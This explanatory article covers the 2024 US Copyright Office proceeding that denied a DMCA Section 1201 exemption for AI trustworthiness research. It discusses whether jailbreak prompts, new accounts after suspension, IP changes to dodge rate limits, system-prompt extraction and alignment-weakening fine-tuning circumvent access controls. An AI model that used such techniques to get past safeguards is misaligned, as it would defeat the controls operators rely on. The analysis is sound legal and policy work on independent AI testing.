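# The 2024 Copyright Office proceeding on a DMCA exemption for AI trustworthiness research

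## The law on digital locks and the request for an AI research exemption

US copyright law forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including the software in cars, phones and web services. In August 2023 Jonathan Weiss asked the US Copyright Office to lift that ban for researchers who study bias in generative AI models, the kind that produce text or images. Security companies, policy groups and academics joined him and widened the request to what they came to call AI trustworthiness research, meaning good-faith testing of AI systems for bias, discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful outputs, as distinct from testing for security flaws. Trade groups for film, music, games, news and apps opposed it. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the formal decision, denied the request in a rule that took effect on 28 October 2024. The head of the Copyright Office had advised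 her to do so, chiefly because the ban probably did not apply to the research.

### What Section 1201 forbids

The ban is in Section 1201 of Title 17 of the United States Code. Congress added it in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which implemented two international copyright treaties. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the official recommendation in the proceeding, Congress feared that digital technology would allow piracy on a scale unknown in the analog world, so it gave legal backing to the technical measures that copyright owners use to protect their works.

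Under Section 1201(a)(1), no person may "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. The statute defines circumvention as descrambling or decrypting a work, or otherwise acting to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" a measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if, "in the ordinary course of its operation", a user can reach the work only by applying information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority. DVD encryption is an access control because the player has to apply a licensed key before the film will run. A password gate on a website is also an access control.

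This wording does not require that anyone copy or pirate the work afterwards. Copyright law treats computer programs as literary works, so the ban also covers locks on software. A person who breaks one to repair a tractor or examine a voting machine may be liable without infringing any copyright. The Office said in 2018 that many activities for which people seek exemptions seem to "have little to do with the consumption of creative content".

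Anyone injured by a violation can sue under Section 1203 of the same title. A court can issue an injunction and award either actual damages and the violator's profits or statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. The total could be large if the court counted every attempt in an automated test separately. The court can also triple the award against a person who commits another violation within three years. Section 1204 adds criminal penalties for people who act willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A first offence carries a fine of up to $500,000 and up to five years in prison, and the maximums double for later offences. An academic who tests a chatbot for bias would seldom meet those conditions, and Section 1204 does not apply to nonprofit educational institutions, so the legal risk is mainly civil.

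Congress wrote permanent exemptions into Section 1201 for certain activities of libraries, schools and law enforcement, and for reverse engineering, encryption research, security testing, and the protection of minors and personal information. None of them mentions bias or harmful output.

### The triennial rulemaking

While the bill was before Congress, the House Commerce Committee worried that a flat ban on circumvention would undermine fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works, such as criticism, teaching and research. Congress responded with what the committee called a "fail-safe" mechanism, which lets the Librarian of Congress waive the ban every three years for particular classes of works. Each waiver lasts until the next round. The first rulemaking, in 2000, produced two exemptions, and the ninth, which ended in 2024, produced more than two dozen.

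The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office (Shira Perlmutter in 2024), gathers petitions, comments and testimony and then sends the Librarian a recommendation. The Register must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, but need not follow its advice. "There may be places where we disagree, and that has happened over the years," the Office's general counsel, Suzanne Wilson, said in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. Carla Hayden, the Librarian in 2024, adopted the Register's recommendation in full, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records, so the decision rests on the Register's reasoning.

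People who want an exemption have to establish four things, which the Office set out for this round in a notice in the Federal Register (2023):

- The class includes at least some works that copyright protects.
- The use that people want to make of those works is likely to be noninfringing. A merely plausible argument for fair use is not enough, and the Office does not treat the rulemaking as a place to break new ground in fair use law.
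- The circumvention ban is the cause of the users' difficulty.
- Users suffer adverse effects now, or are likely to within the next three years.

The AI case was decided on causation and adverse effects. Harm does not count if it comes from market trends, other technology or changes in the role of distributors and intermediaries. The effects must also be "distinct, verifiable and measurable", which rules out mere inconvenience and isolated cases. The Register weighs five statutory factors in judging them: the availability of works in general; their availability for nonprofit archival, preservation and educational purposes; the ban's effect on criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research; the effect of circumvention on the market for the works; and anything else the Librarian considers appropriate.

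The standard of proof is the preponderance of the evidence, which means the record as a whole must show that harm from the ban is more likely than not. In practice, supporters of an exemption have to produce that evidence, since they know their own difficulties best, and they lose if the record is evenly balanced. For harm that has not yet happened, the U.S. Copyright Office also cites a 1998 House committee analysis that would allow an exemption only in "extraordinary circumstances", on evidence that is "highly specific, strong and persuasive". That language is hard to reconcile with a more-likely-than-not test. Either standard is difficult to meet for people who claim a chilling effect, because a study that a researcher decided not to attempt leaves little evidence.

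The Register can also revise a proposed exemption. An exemption must cover a "particular class of works", which Congress meant to be narrower than a whole category such as literary works. The Office may narrow the class further by type of use or user so that it matches the evidence.

An exemption covers only the act of circumvention. Section 1201 separately bans trafficking in tools made for circumvention, and the Librarian cannot waive that ban. She also cannot excuse a breach of contract or a violation of another statute, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. An AI company's terms of service would still have bound researchers. Supporters accepted these limits. At the hearing in April 2024, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council (HPC), a group that defends good-faith security research, agreed that AI companies could continue to suspend accounts,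 according to the transcript in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024). He wanted protection from liability under Section 1201.

### The security research exemption and its gap

Security researchers already had a temporary exemption, which lets them circumvent access controls on computer programs for good-faith security research if they lawfully acquired the device on which the program runs or have permission from the owner or operator of the computer system. They must work in an environment designed to avoid harm to the public, and they may not handle their findings in a way that facilitates infringement. Four petitions asked the Office to renew the exemption in 2023, and nobody objected. According to the Federal Register notice, the computer scientists Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin reported in one petition that copyright holders had continued to threaten one of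 the two men with litigation over his work on voting systems.

The exemption defines security research as testing, investigating or correcting a "security flaw or vulnerability", and requires researchers to use what they learn primarily to promote security or safety. A lot of AI research fits these terms. OpenPolicy (2023), a company that represents technology start-ups in policy debates, thought the exemption might already cover research on AI bias where the risk concerned the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or the physical safety of users. But a secure system can still treat people unfairly. HackerOne's *Short Comment to US Copyright Office* (2023) gave the example of AI that worsens racial discrimination in housing or lending. HPC pointed to a generative system that a user manipulates into producing synthetic child abuse material.

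HackerOne, which has outside researchers test its clients' systems, said only that the existing exemption "may be interpreted" to exclude such work. OpenPolicy also spoke of uncertainty. The supporters were therefore claiming that the wording left researchers in doubt and that doubt alone could deter them. HackerOne asked the Office for a new exemption for research on harms outside security and a statement of how far the existing exemption already protected AI research.

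### From bias to trustworthiness

Weiss's petition was much narrower than what followed. According to LexBlog, he worked for Chinnu, an information technology security and consulting company. He asked that researchers be allowed to circumvent access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases" and to share the techniques that exposed those biases. To prevent misuse, he proposed three conditions: researchers must intend to identify and address biases, not exploit them; they must protect personal data; and they should work with the developers to fix what they find. He supplied no regulatory text. He also did not explain how access controls kept researchers out, an omission the Office pointed out at once.

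In October 2023 the Office sorted eleven petitions for new or expanded exemptions into seven classes, and Weiss's became Class 4, "Computer Programs—Generative AI Research". The Office's notice asked commenters to describe the relevant access controls "with specificity", to say whether researchers could reach the software without circumvention, and to give the legal basis for calling their uses noninfringing. Weiss filed no comment in the first round and did not appear at the hearing, but in a later reply he endorsed the proposal as others had developed it.

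HackerOne, HPC and OpenPolicy all argued in December 2023 that the exemption should extend beyond bias to discrimination and other harmful or undesirable outputs. They also wanted it to cover more than generative AI. HPC's comment repeatedly referred to generative systems, but its draft text covered computer programs on any device or network "on which an AI system operates", for "good-faith AI alignment research". OpenPolicy built on that draft and said explicitly that the exemption should apply to all AI systems. It also wanted to drop or clarify the word "solely", which HPC had taken from the security research exemption, because commercial auditors or participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws) would do much of the testing.

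The Joint Academic Researchers, a group from MIT, Princeton and Stanford who filed together in March 2024, preferred "trustworthiness" to "alignment" as the more common and more broadly defined term, and the Hacking Policy Council (HPC) adopted it in its reply. The two groups' letter summarising a meeting with the Copyright Office, *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), traces "trustworthiness" to the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and to an international standard. HPC's final text covered researchers who test an AI system in good faith for bias, discrimination, infringement or "harmful outputs", which it did not define.

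The proposed exemption's other conditions came almost word for word from the security research exemption, including the requirement that research be done on a lawfully acquired device or with the operator's permission. That requirement suits research on a voting machine in a laboratory better than research on a hosted AI system such as ChatGPT, which runs on servers that the researcher does not own and that the provider may not want anyone to probe. NTIA proposed omitting the requirement when it backed the exemption in September 2024.

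At the hearing, Geiger listed the copyrighted works and access controls that the exemption was meant to cover. The works were the code of the user interface, the code that drives the algorithm, and the programming interfaces (APIs) through which other software connects to the system. The access controls were account requirements, rate limits (caps on how often a user can send requests), and algorithmic safeguards, meaning the filters, hidden instructions and training that keep a system from producing unwanted output.

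The dates below come from the U.S. Copyright Office's Recommendation, *Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2024* (2024), and from the final rule in the Federal Register (2024).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 June 2023 | The Copyright Office opens the ninth triennial rulemaking |
| 25 August 2023 | Deadline for new petitions, Weiss's among them |
| 19 October 2023 | The Office publishes its notice and creates Class 4 |
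| 22 December 2023 | First comments due, from supporters and neutral parties |
| 20 February 2024 | Opponents' comments due |
| 19 March 2024 | Reply comments due |
| 17 April 2024 | Online hearing on Class 4 |
| 20 August 2024 | HPC and the Joint Academic Researchers send their letter on the meeting of 14 August |
| 24 September 2024 | NTIA writes to the Register in support of an exemption |
| 18 October 2024 | The Register recommends denial |
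| 28 October 2024 | The final rule appears and takes effect, without an exemption for Class 4 |

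## The case for the exemption and the case against it

### Why researchers wanted protection

The supporters based their case on a comparison with security research. Outsiders who test a car or a voting machine can find flaws that the manufacturer missed, and the security research exemption protects them from Section 1201. People who test chatbots for discrimination or dangerous advice could not be sure of the same protection, although they often use the same methods. Josh Harguess, chief of AI security at the company Cranium AI, told the hearing that red teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its weaknesses, reveals both security problems and bias, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's transcript.

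Research that HPC cited supports his point. In *Do Anything Now*, Xinyue Shen and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts (inputs written to get answers that a chatbot would normally refuse to give) in thirteen scenarios based on OpenAI's usage policy. One scenario was malware, which is a security matter, while others included hate speech, fraud and health advice. The U.S. Copyright Office noted that the techniques did not vary meaningfully with the goal. The existing exemption might therefore cover a researcher's malware prompts but not the hate speech prompts, even if the researcher used the same method on the same system.

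Some of this testing is hard to do except as an outsider. Amit Elazari, the chief executive of OpenPolicy, described sock-puppet audits, in which researchers create fictitious users with different characteristics and compare how a system treats them. Terms of use can prohibit this. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, the plaintiffs planned to give employment websites false information to see whether the sites discriminated by race or gender. A federal court held in 2020 that the plan would not be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to NTIA's letter to the Register, *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024). Outsiders had also tested generative AI. Gary Marcus and Reid Southen reported in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024) that the image generator Midjourney readily produced copyrighted images. That result was relevant to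 the film studios, whose trade association opposed the exemption.

Researchers could ask AI companies for permission, which would remove the risk under Section 1201. HPC argued that needing permission would reduce the independence, volume and diversity of testing. A company can turn down a study that might embarrass it, and a researcher who hopes for future access has a reason to be lenient. DVD CCA and AACS LA, two of the opponents, answered that nobody had shown that researchers were unable to work with the companies, rather than "simply preferring not to".

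### The text that HPC proposed

HPC's final draft had five paragraphs, which the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers attached to their letter of August 2024:

1. The exemption covers computer programs. Researchers may circumvent access controls on any device that runs an AI system, provided they acquired it lawfully, or on another computer or network if its owner or operator authorises them. Their sole purpose must be good-faith AI trustworthiness research.
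2. Such research means accessing a program solely to test an AI system for bias, discrimination, infringement or harmful outputs. Researchers must work in an environment designed to avoid harm to anyone. They must use what they learn primarily to promote the system's trustworthiness, and may not handle it in a way that facilitates copyright infringement.
3. "Artificial intelligence" has the meaning it has in an existing federal statute: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set.
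4. An "AI system" is any software, hardware, data system or tool that works "in whole or in part using AI".
5. Researchers who qualify may still be liable under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

HPC defended the third and fourth paragraphs by pointing to similar definitions in federal guidance, the EU's AI Act and the recommendations of the OECD, an intergovernmental body. Those documents set general rules for AI, so their drafters had reason to define it broadly, but an exemption from Section 1201 has to describe a narrow class of works. The opponents' best argument rested on the words "in part".

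### Support from government

Two days before the hearing, the Justice Department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section wrote to the Copyright Office. In the passages that NTIA quotes, the section said that independent red teaming would "likely be essential" to the integrity and safety of AI systems. It said that research into bias and other harmful outputs could play a "similar, critical, role" to that of computer security research. It also acknowledged that the security research exemption might not cover research outside security.

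The department recommended that the Office consider clarifying the existing exemption so that it plainly applied to good-faith security research on AI. It also recommended that the Office "consider how best to clarify or amend the existing exemptions" to cover research into bias and other harmful and unlawful outputs. The department thus favoured protecting this research but left the form of protection to the Office, and did not endorse the Hacking Policy Council's text. The Council and Joint Academic Researchers nevertheless told the Office that the department "unequivocally supports the proposed exemption". They had some basis for this, since the section also wrote in the letter that research on potentially harmful outputs "should be similarly exempted".

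Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, also preferred to build on the existing exemption. In a letter his office published in *Senate Intel Chairman Urges U.S. Copyright Office to Expand Good-Faith Security Research* (2024), he urged the Copyright Office to consider expanding it to "both security and safety flaws or vulnerabilities", with safety to include bias and other harmful outputs. He reasoned that because AI systems do not behave predictably, security vulnerabilities are no longer the only flaws that enable misuse.

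Warner attached the condition that the exemption should not protect research intended to defeat watermarks or content credentials unless there were "very clear indicia of good faith". Some AI companies add these marks to their systems' output, which helps people recognise synthetic images and trace where they came from. HPC replied that its safeguards already supplied such indicia, but its text did not mention watermarks.

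Weiss, the original petitioner, told FedScoop that he did not care whether the Office expanded the existing security research exemption or created a new one. But the choice mattered when NTIA later suggested reading the existing exemption to cover some of this work. The Register declined, partly because nobody had asked to expand that exemption through the rulemaking process.

NTIA came closest to HPC's position. In September 2024 it recommended an exemption in almost the same words, without requiring a lawfully acquired device or the owner's permission. The agency observed that operators had not authorised most of the research in the record, so the requirement would have excluded the people the exemption was for. It had also found in 2021 that security researchers did not always know what "lawfully acquired" meant.

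NTIA doubted that several of the activities the supporters described were circumvention. It asked the Office to grant the exemption if Section 1201 applied, and to say so explicitly if it did not.

### What the opponents feared

Three filings opposed the exemption in February 2024. No AI developer submitted one in its own name, and the groups that did were mostly worried about the exemption's effect on other products.

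ACT | The App Association, a trade group, warned of damage to "all software markets", including mobile apps, business software and firmware. DVD CCA and AACS LA license the encryption that protects DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and they depend on manufacturers to build players that keep that encryption intact. The Joint Creators (the Entertainment Software Association, the Motion Picture Association, the News/Media Alliance and the Recording Industry Association of America) were concerned about creative work distributed through games and online services, many of which now use AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI Hacking Exemption Strongly Opposed by Tech, Publishing Groups* (2024) reported that the commenters predicted piracy, more cyberattacks and weaker incentives to innovate.

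Steven Englund, the lawyer for the Joint Creators, objected that the supporters talked about chatbots but had drafted a much broader exemption. Their text was not limited to the kinds of code Geiger had listed at the hearing. Englund said that once a device was permitted, the exemption applied to "any computer under the sun". He thought it could reach video games with AI features and the login systems of Spotify and Netflix, whose recommendations rely on AI. Morgan Reed, the president of ACT, called AI "essentially a marketing term" and pointed out that people sometimes apply it to a sophisticated rules engine, a program that follows hand-written instructions.

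Geiger accepted Englund's list of software but answered that the security research exemption is broader still, since it covers computer programs whether or not they run AI. That is a fair reply about the works, but it answers the complaint about purposes less well, because HPC had left "harmful outputs" undefined. DVD CCA and AACS LA called the stated purposes "effectively without any limit at all".

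Michael Ayers of AACS LA, a disc licensor, asked about a Blu-ray player with an AI tool that sharpens low-resolution video. He asked whether the exemption would cover the player, and perhaps the disc in it, if somebody wanted to test whether the tool treated faces of different races differently. Geiger called this "a terrific example" of research that the exemption should protect. His answer was consistent with his text, and it confirmed the licensors' fear. Ayers pointed out that such a test would involve encrypted systems and would take more than a fake identity or a breach of the terms of use. DVD CCA and AACS LA argued that permission to break disc encryption would increase piracy, and that even well-meant circumvention could compromise the whole protection scheme. HPC's text did forbid researchers to use their findings in a way that facilitated infringement, but pirates can use a method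 for breaking a disc's encryption even if a researcher discovered it.

The opponents also defended the controls on hosted services. Reed said a red teamer who does not warn the company in advance is, from the company's perspective, "essentially a potentially malicious hacker." Englund added that limits on use and on multiple accounts ration computing capacity, so people who exceed them may be taking it from other customers. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT who spoke for the Joint Academic Researchers, replied that the researchers he knew paid for their accounts and used the systems normally, except that they were doing research.

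The last objection was about timing. The Joint Creators called the petition a "back-door mechanism to create new law" while AI was in its early stages. They pointed to the Copyright Office's study of AI, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a request by the National Institute of Standards and Technology for information on red teaming. ACT thought policymakers and regulators should settle such questions. At the hearing, Reed agreed that bias testing was "really important" but said he doubted that the proceeding was the right venue.

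Geiger replied that the Copyright Office was "the only venue" for relief from Section 1201. Congress could also have changed the statute, but no other agency could have granted the exemption. The risk of acting too early was limited, since any exemption would have expired after three years unless someone sought to renew it. The Register recommended denial without relying on prematurity. She gave more weight to the opponents' arguments that the supporters had identified no access control that the research would circumvent and that the companies' contracts were the real obstacle.

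### How the Register narrowed the class

The Register agreed that HPC's text was too broad and narrowed the class before analysing it. Her version covered computer programs that are components of generative AI systems, only where researchers circumvent access controls on hosted systems. The U.S. Copyright Office gives a separate reason for each limit.

HPC's phrase "on which an AI system operates" would have covered every program on a device that also ran AI. The Register narrowed this to components of the AI system itself, such as the web interface through which a user reaches a language model. She left out non-generative AI because the supporters had given no specific example of Section 1201 impeding research on it. Longpre had told the hearing that such research was needed because facial recognition raises the same concerns about bias, but the Register wanted evidence that Section 1201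 had obstructed the research.

She limited the class to hosted systems because the record was almost entirely about services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. The supporters had complained of account requirements and rate limits, and nothing in the record suggested that these hamper people who run a model on their own machines. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) reported that independent researchers concentrated on Meta's open models because they could download and test them without risking an account.

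The Register sided with the supporters on the question of the research's purpose, accepting "AI trustworthiness research" as a single category despite the opponents' objection that it was limitless. She did so largely because the studies in the record used similar techniques to look for different kinds of harm.

The Register's redrafting removed most of the grounds for the piracy objection. The redrafted class excluded Blu-ray players, televisions, and streaming services that use AI only to recommend films. She found that the general warnings from ACT and the disc licensors did not appear to apply to this class, and she treated the effect on the market for copyrighted works as neutral.

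The remaining issue was research on other people's servers without their consent. HPC's draft required the server operator's permission, and the Register pointed out that an exemption limited to authorised circumvention would be unnecessary. NTIA's version removed the requirement. The Register called that a "dramatic expansion over past exemptions", which had applied to works and devices that people had lawfully acquired or could lawfully access. She said she would have "significant reservations" about such an expansion and would have to consider the risk of abuse, the cost to companies of answering large volumes of prompts, and the effect on their ability to offer free or cheap services.

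The permission requirement made the supporters' exemption resemble ones the Office had granted before, but it also meant the exemption did little for the researchers in the record. An exemption without the requirement would have been useful but unprecedented. Longpre's point about paid accounts partly addresses the concern about cost, but neither HPC's text nor NTIA's required researchers to pay. The Register did not have to resolve the matter because she recommended denial on other grounds.

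### Whether the research was fair use

An exemption can protect only noninfringing uses, so the supporters had to show that the research did not infringe copyright in the AI systems. They argued first that the research copied only trivial amounts, and that copyright might not protect some components of the systems. They also argued that any copying that would otherwise infringe was fair use, which depends on four statutory factors. The U.S. Copyright Office sets out both sides' arguments on each factor.

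The first factor is the purpose and character of the use. HPC and the Joint Academic Researchers said that researchers study a system to find and correct its flaws, and publish assessments that are wholly different in nature from the software. This makes the use transformative, in copyright terms. The Joint Academic Researchers added that the uses would be noncommercial. Englund objected, correctly, that the proposed text did not limit the exemption to noncommercial uses. He also feared that people who got into a system could use whatever creative content they found there.

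The second factor, the nature of the copyrighted work, favours users more when the work is functional than when it is imaginative. HPC said its researchers were interested in functional code. Englund answered that the works might include films and games if the exemption covered DVD players, streaming services and consoles.

On the third factor, the amount used, HPC argued that researchers might access significant portions of an AI system but would need to reproduce only small portions to demonstrate their findings. The opponents did not address this factor.

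The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the work. A paper about a chatbot's biases does not replace the chatbot, and HPC argued that correcting the flaws would make the product more valuable. Englund thought market harm was possible if researchers exposed creative works. An AI company might also lose customers because of a damaging paper, but NTIA noted that harm to reputation does not count under this factor.

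Englund's objections on the second and fourth factors depended on the breadth of HPC's draft, and they became much weaker once the Register confined the class to hosted generative AI. The Register concluded that all four factors would favour the researchers, and NTIA also found that the factors together strongly supported fair use. Her conclusion was conditional, because fair use is a defence and she thought it unclear whether an AI company could make out even an initial case of infringement. Copyright probably protected some of the component programs, but the record was "thin" on which works researchers reached, and people who use a hosted system may never gain access to the underlying model. She described the research as valuable and likely noninfringing, which met one requirement for an exemption, but this was not enough because, in her view, Section 1201 did not apply to the research.

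## Whether Section 1201 covers new accounts, rate limits and prompts

The opponents had complained since February 2024 that they could not tell which access controls the researchers wanted to circumvent. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the Joint Creators said that the supporters had not identified "the specific TPMs (if any)" protecting generative AI models. The record usually calls an access control a TPM, short for technological protection measure. DVD CCA and AACS LA noted that the supporters discussed password-protected accounts but never said they wanted to bypass a password. The two licensors said the other barriers did not appear to control access to the models.

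The supporters replied in March by naming account requirements, rate limits and algorithmic safeguards, the same three barriers that Geiger later listed at the hearing. The Joint Academic Researchers gave a longer list of examples of what "could theoretically amount to" access controls. In August, the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers were firmer. They wrote, "These TPMs are not theoretical," and pointed to researchers who had run into them. The dispute was over whether Section 1201 protects barriers of this kind, since nobody doubted that they existed.

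A person violates the ban only if the barrier "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work and the person circumvents it. The Register considered both conditions for each barrier. At the hearing, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's transcript, Geiger described a researcher who needs an account to study discrimination in a hosted AI system. The operator discovers the research and suspends the account. The researcher then signs up again with a new username and password, and perhaps a new email address and credit card, although the terms of service allow only one account per person.

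### The account

Nobody disputed that a login can be an access control. The Register called systems that check a user's credentials a "paradigmatic example". Entering a password or key is the "application of information" that the statute requires. A federal court in New York had reached the same conclusion about a password-protected web service in 2004, in *I.M.S. Inquiry Management Systems v. Berkshire Information Systems*.

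The same court held, however, that the defendant, Berkshire, had not circumvented the login. I.M.S. never accused Berkshire of getting in without a password, and had itself generated the one Berkshire used. Berkshire had therefore not bypassed the login in its "gatekeeping capacity". On this view, using a password without permission is not circumvention, though it may be wrongful in other ways.

Later courts reached the same conclusion. A California court held in *iSpot.tv v. Teyfukova* (2023) that circumvention takes "some manipulation of the technological measure at hand", and that giving someone else a username and password is not enough. In *Dish Network v. World Cable* (2012), a New York court said that gaining access by deception was not the kind of circumvention Congress meant to combat, which is relevant to a researcher who signs up again without mentioning the earlier ban. According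 to the Register, most district courts agree that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even if the user has no authority to use them. She did not name any that disagree, and all the decisions she cited for the point came from trial courts.

HPC argued that the researcher might circumvent the account requirement both by signing up with the intention of breaking the terms and by signing up again after the ban. NTIA rejected both arguments because in each case the operator issued the researcher an account, even if it would have refused had it known about the research.

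Geiger relied on the wording of the statute, which lists "avoid" and "bypass" alongside decryption. He told the hearing that a person could therefore circumvent a login without trying one password after another in a brute-force attack. He was right that the words are broad, but a researcher with a second account enters a valid password at the login. The researcher has avoided the operator's decision to exclude them, which is not in itself a technological measure.

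The supporters said the barrier was account suspension, which operators often impose because of the terms of service. They did not claim that the terms themselves were an access control. The Copyright Office had addressed a similar point in 2003, concluding that people who accept a licence, gain access and then break its terms do not violate the circumvention ban. David Taylor of DVD CCA brought up that opinion at the hearing, and NTIA also cited it.

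NTIA also warned that if opening a second account counted as circumvention, anyone suspended from any online service could be liable under Section 1201 for signing up again, and "run-of-the-mill disagreements" between companies and their users might become criminal matters. The agency compared this with *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court refused to read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as making it a crime to break a computer-use policy. The comparison is a little strained, since the criminal penalties in Section 1204 apply only to people who act willfully and for gain. Most suspended users would not face them, though a commercial auditor might have reason to worry. Even civil liability would be a strange result for what is normally a breach of contract.

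The Register's conclusion does not protect people who break into the login system. The Joint Academic Researchers had said that a suspended researcher might open a new account, borrow a colleague's or use "some other mechanism". The Register noted that Section 1201 could apply if that other mechanism was hacking. NTIA's examples were a suspended user guessing the new password to the old account or breaking into the operator's servers to restore it. The Register did not endorse opening new accounts either, writing in a footnote, "This is not an approval of this conduct."

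### The rate limit

A researcher with a working account wants to send many prompts, because a test for bias depends on comparing many answers. The system returns an error after too many requests in a short time. HPC said that researchers deal with this by having their software slow down automatically, changing their network address, or opening another account.

The Register found that a rate limit is not an access control. The statute describes a barrier that a user passes by applying information, a process or a treatment, whereas a rate limit only requires the user to wait. NTIA agreed that rate limits fall outside the law, but mainly because a limit takes effect only after the user has reached the program. That reason is less convincing because, unlike the Register's, it does not distinguish a rate limit from the lock on a rented film. The lock may also take effect only after the customer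 has started watching, but it would probably still count as an access control if the player has to check for a valid licence.

She also doubted that the researchers were circumventing anything. Software that slows down when it receives an error is complying with the rate limit, and OpenAI's public documentation explains how to write such software, with example code.

Changing a network address is a harder case, because the purpose is to keep the operator from recognising the user. The Register relied on *CouponCabin v. Savings.com*, a 2016 decision by a federal court in Indiana. CouponCabin had blocked all traffic from certain cloud and internet providers, including that of legitimate users. The court held that the block did not effectively control access, because the defendants could still reach the site through other providers.

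That decision should be read narrowly. Section 1201 still covers a lock that somebody has found a way around; otherwise it would protect only locks that nobody can break. The better explanation for the decision is that CouponCabin had left the site open to visitors from every other provider, who needed no key. The same reasoning would apply to an operator that blocks a banned user's old network address but accepts sign-ups from all others. The Register was cautious on this point, calling the record on changing addresses thin and writing only that the practice "does not appear" to involve circumventing an effective control.

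### Filters, instructions and training

The researcher next asks for something that the operator does not want the system to produce. HPC called the measures that might prevent an answer algorithmic safeguards, and the Register sorted them into three kinds:

- External filters are separate programs that check the user's prompt before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user. Some look for banned words. Others are themselves language models. Nvidia, for example, has described a filter that asks a second model whether an answer is legal, ethical and harmless, and tells it to reply yes or no.
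- System prompts are instructions that the operator adds to the user's text without showing them to the user. They might tell the system that it is a chat assistant and should give helpful and harmless answers.
- Alignment training is further training that makes a model less likely to produce objectionable text. It alters the model itself, so there is no separate gate in front of the model for a user to pass.

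The Register found that none of these controls access to a work in the sense of the statute. The researcher is already using the system and does not need a password or anything like it to get an answer. An almost unlimited variety of prompts will pass the filters, as will the outputs they produce.

She added that the line between permitted and forbidden prompts is blurred. In a study by Daniel Kang and colleagues that HPC had cited, OpenAI's filters failed to stop 60% of phishing-related content even when the researchers made no attempt to evade them. In a test on 200 requests, Nvidia's safeguards blocked 97% to 99% of the harmful ones but also 2% to 5% of the helpful ones. These figures support her argument less than the point about passwords does, because the statute defines an effective control by how it works, not by how often it succeeds.

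It was also unclear which copyrighted work the safeguards protected. DVD CCA and AACS LA argued that a user who bypasses the safeguards has no more access to the underlying work than before. Taylor compared jailbreak prompts to video game cheats, which change how the game plays for someone who already has it. Geiger had said earlier in the hearing that researchers who bypass the safeguards may "access other features" of a system. But the works he had listed were all parts of the system's code, which does not include the answers a chatbot is forbidden to give. He acknowledged that the output "may or may not be copyrighted".

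Oddly for people resisting an exemption, the opponents took a position that implied the research was already lawful under Section 1201. Taylor said so fairly directly when Kevin Li of NTIA asked about jailbreak prompts. Ayers was "skeptical" that the prompts were circumvention. Englund declined to give an opinion, saying the supporters had not made enough of a record.

The Register thought that jailbreak prompts would not be circumvention even if the safeguards were access controls. Such a prompt may defeat the purpose of a safeguard, but she saw no evidence that the system processes it differently from any other prompt. The filter still runs but detects nothing to block. She acknowledged that jailbreaks containing text that looks meaningless to a human reader came closest to traditional circumvention. But she thought even these might not impair a model's training any more than a cleverly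 worded question does, or an innocent one that happens to produce a forbidden answer.

On its own, this argument would also imply that guessing passwords isn't circumvention, because a login page processes every guess in the same way. Yet both Taylor and NTIA regarded password-guessing as circumvention. Password-guessing differs because a correct password opens something definite that the owner has locked, such as a database or a subscriber's account, while most safeguards only influence what the system will write next.

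The Joint Academic Researchers had also mentioned fine-tuning, in which customers train a model further on their own data. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's earlier alignment training. The Register answered that this can happen even when the customer does not intend it, which made it hard to describe the earlier training as an effective control.

### When a prompt reveals the system prompt

NTIA disagreed with the Register about one use of jailbreak prompts. Suppose the researcher suspects that the operator's hidden instructions (the system prompt) are causing the bias and wants to read them, but the operator has trained the model not to reveal them. NTIA reasoned that the system prompt could be a copyrighted work and that the safeguard normally prevents users from reading it, so a researcher who extracts it with a jailbreak prompt has circumvented an access control. A filter that blocks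 the researcher's questions could be an access control for the same reason. NTIA did not think every jailbreak was circumvention, but it considered this example enough to bring part of the research within Section 1201 and to justify an exemption.

Geiger had taken a similar position at the hearing. He said using a jailbreak prompt would violate the ban if a safeguard was preventing access to information about the system and that information was itself a protected work.

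The Register replied briefly, repeating that jailbreak prompting "as described in the record" was unlikely to involve circumvention and referring to her earlier discussion. But there she had treated system prompts as a means of steering the model's answers, not as texts that somebody might want to read. Her main argument does not easily extend to extracting system prompts, because almost any prompt will get some answer from a chatbot, but very few will get it to reveal its instructions. Extracting them is also not much like cheating in a video game, since the researcher ends up with a text they could not see before.

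One difficulty with NTIA's reading is that, under the statute, an access control requires people to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. At a login, users do this by entering the correct password. A model that refuses to disclose its system prompt has no equivalent, because the operator does not want any user to see the text, and its own staff can presumably read it without asking the chatbot. On a strict reading of the statute, the operator is just withholding the text, and the refusal is not an access control. A court might find that too literal, because it would give less protection to a text that no user may see than to one that paying customers can unlock.

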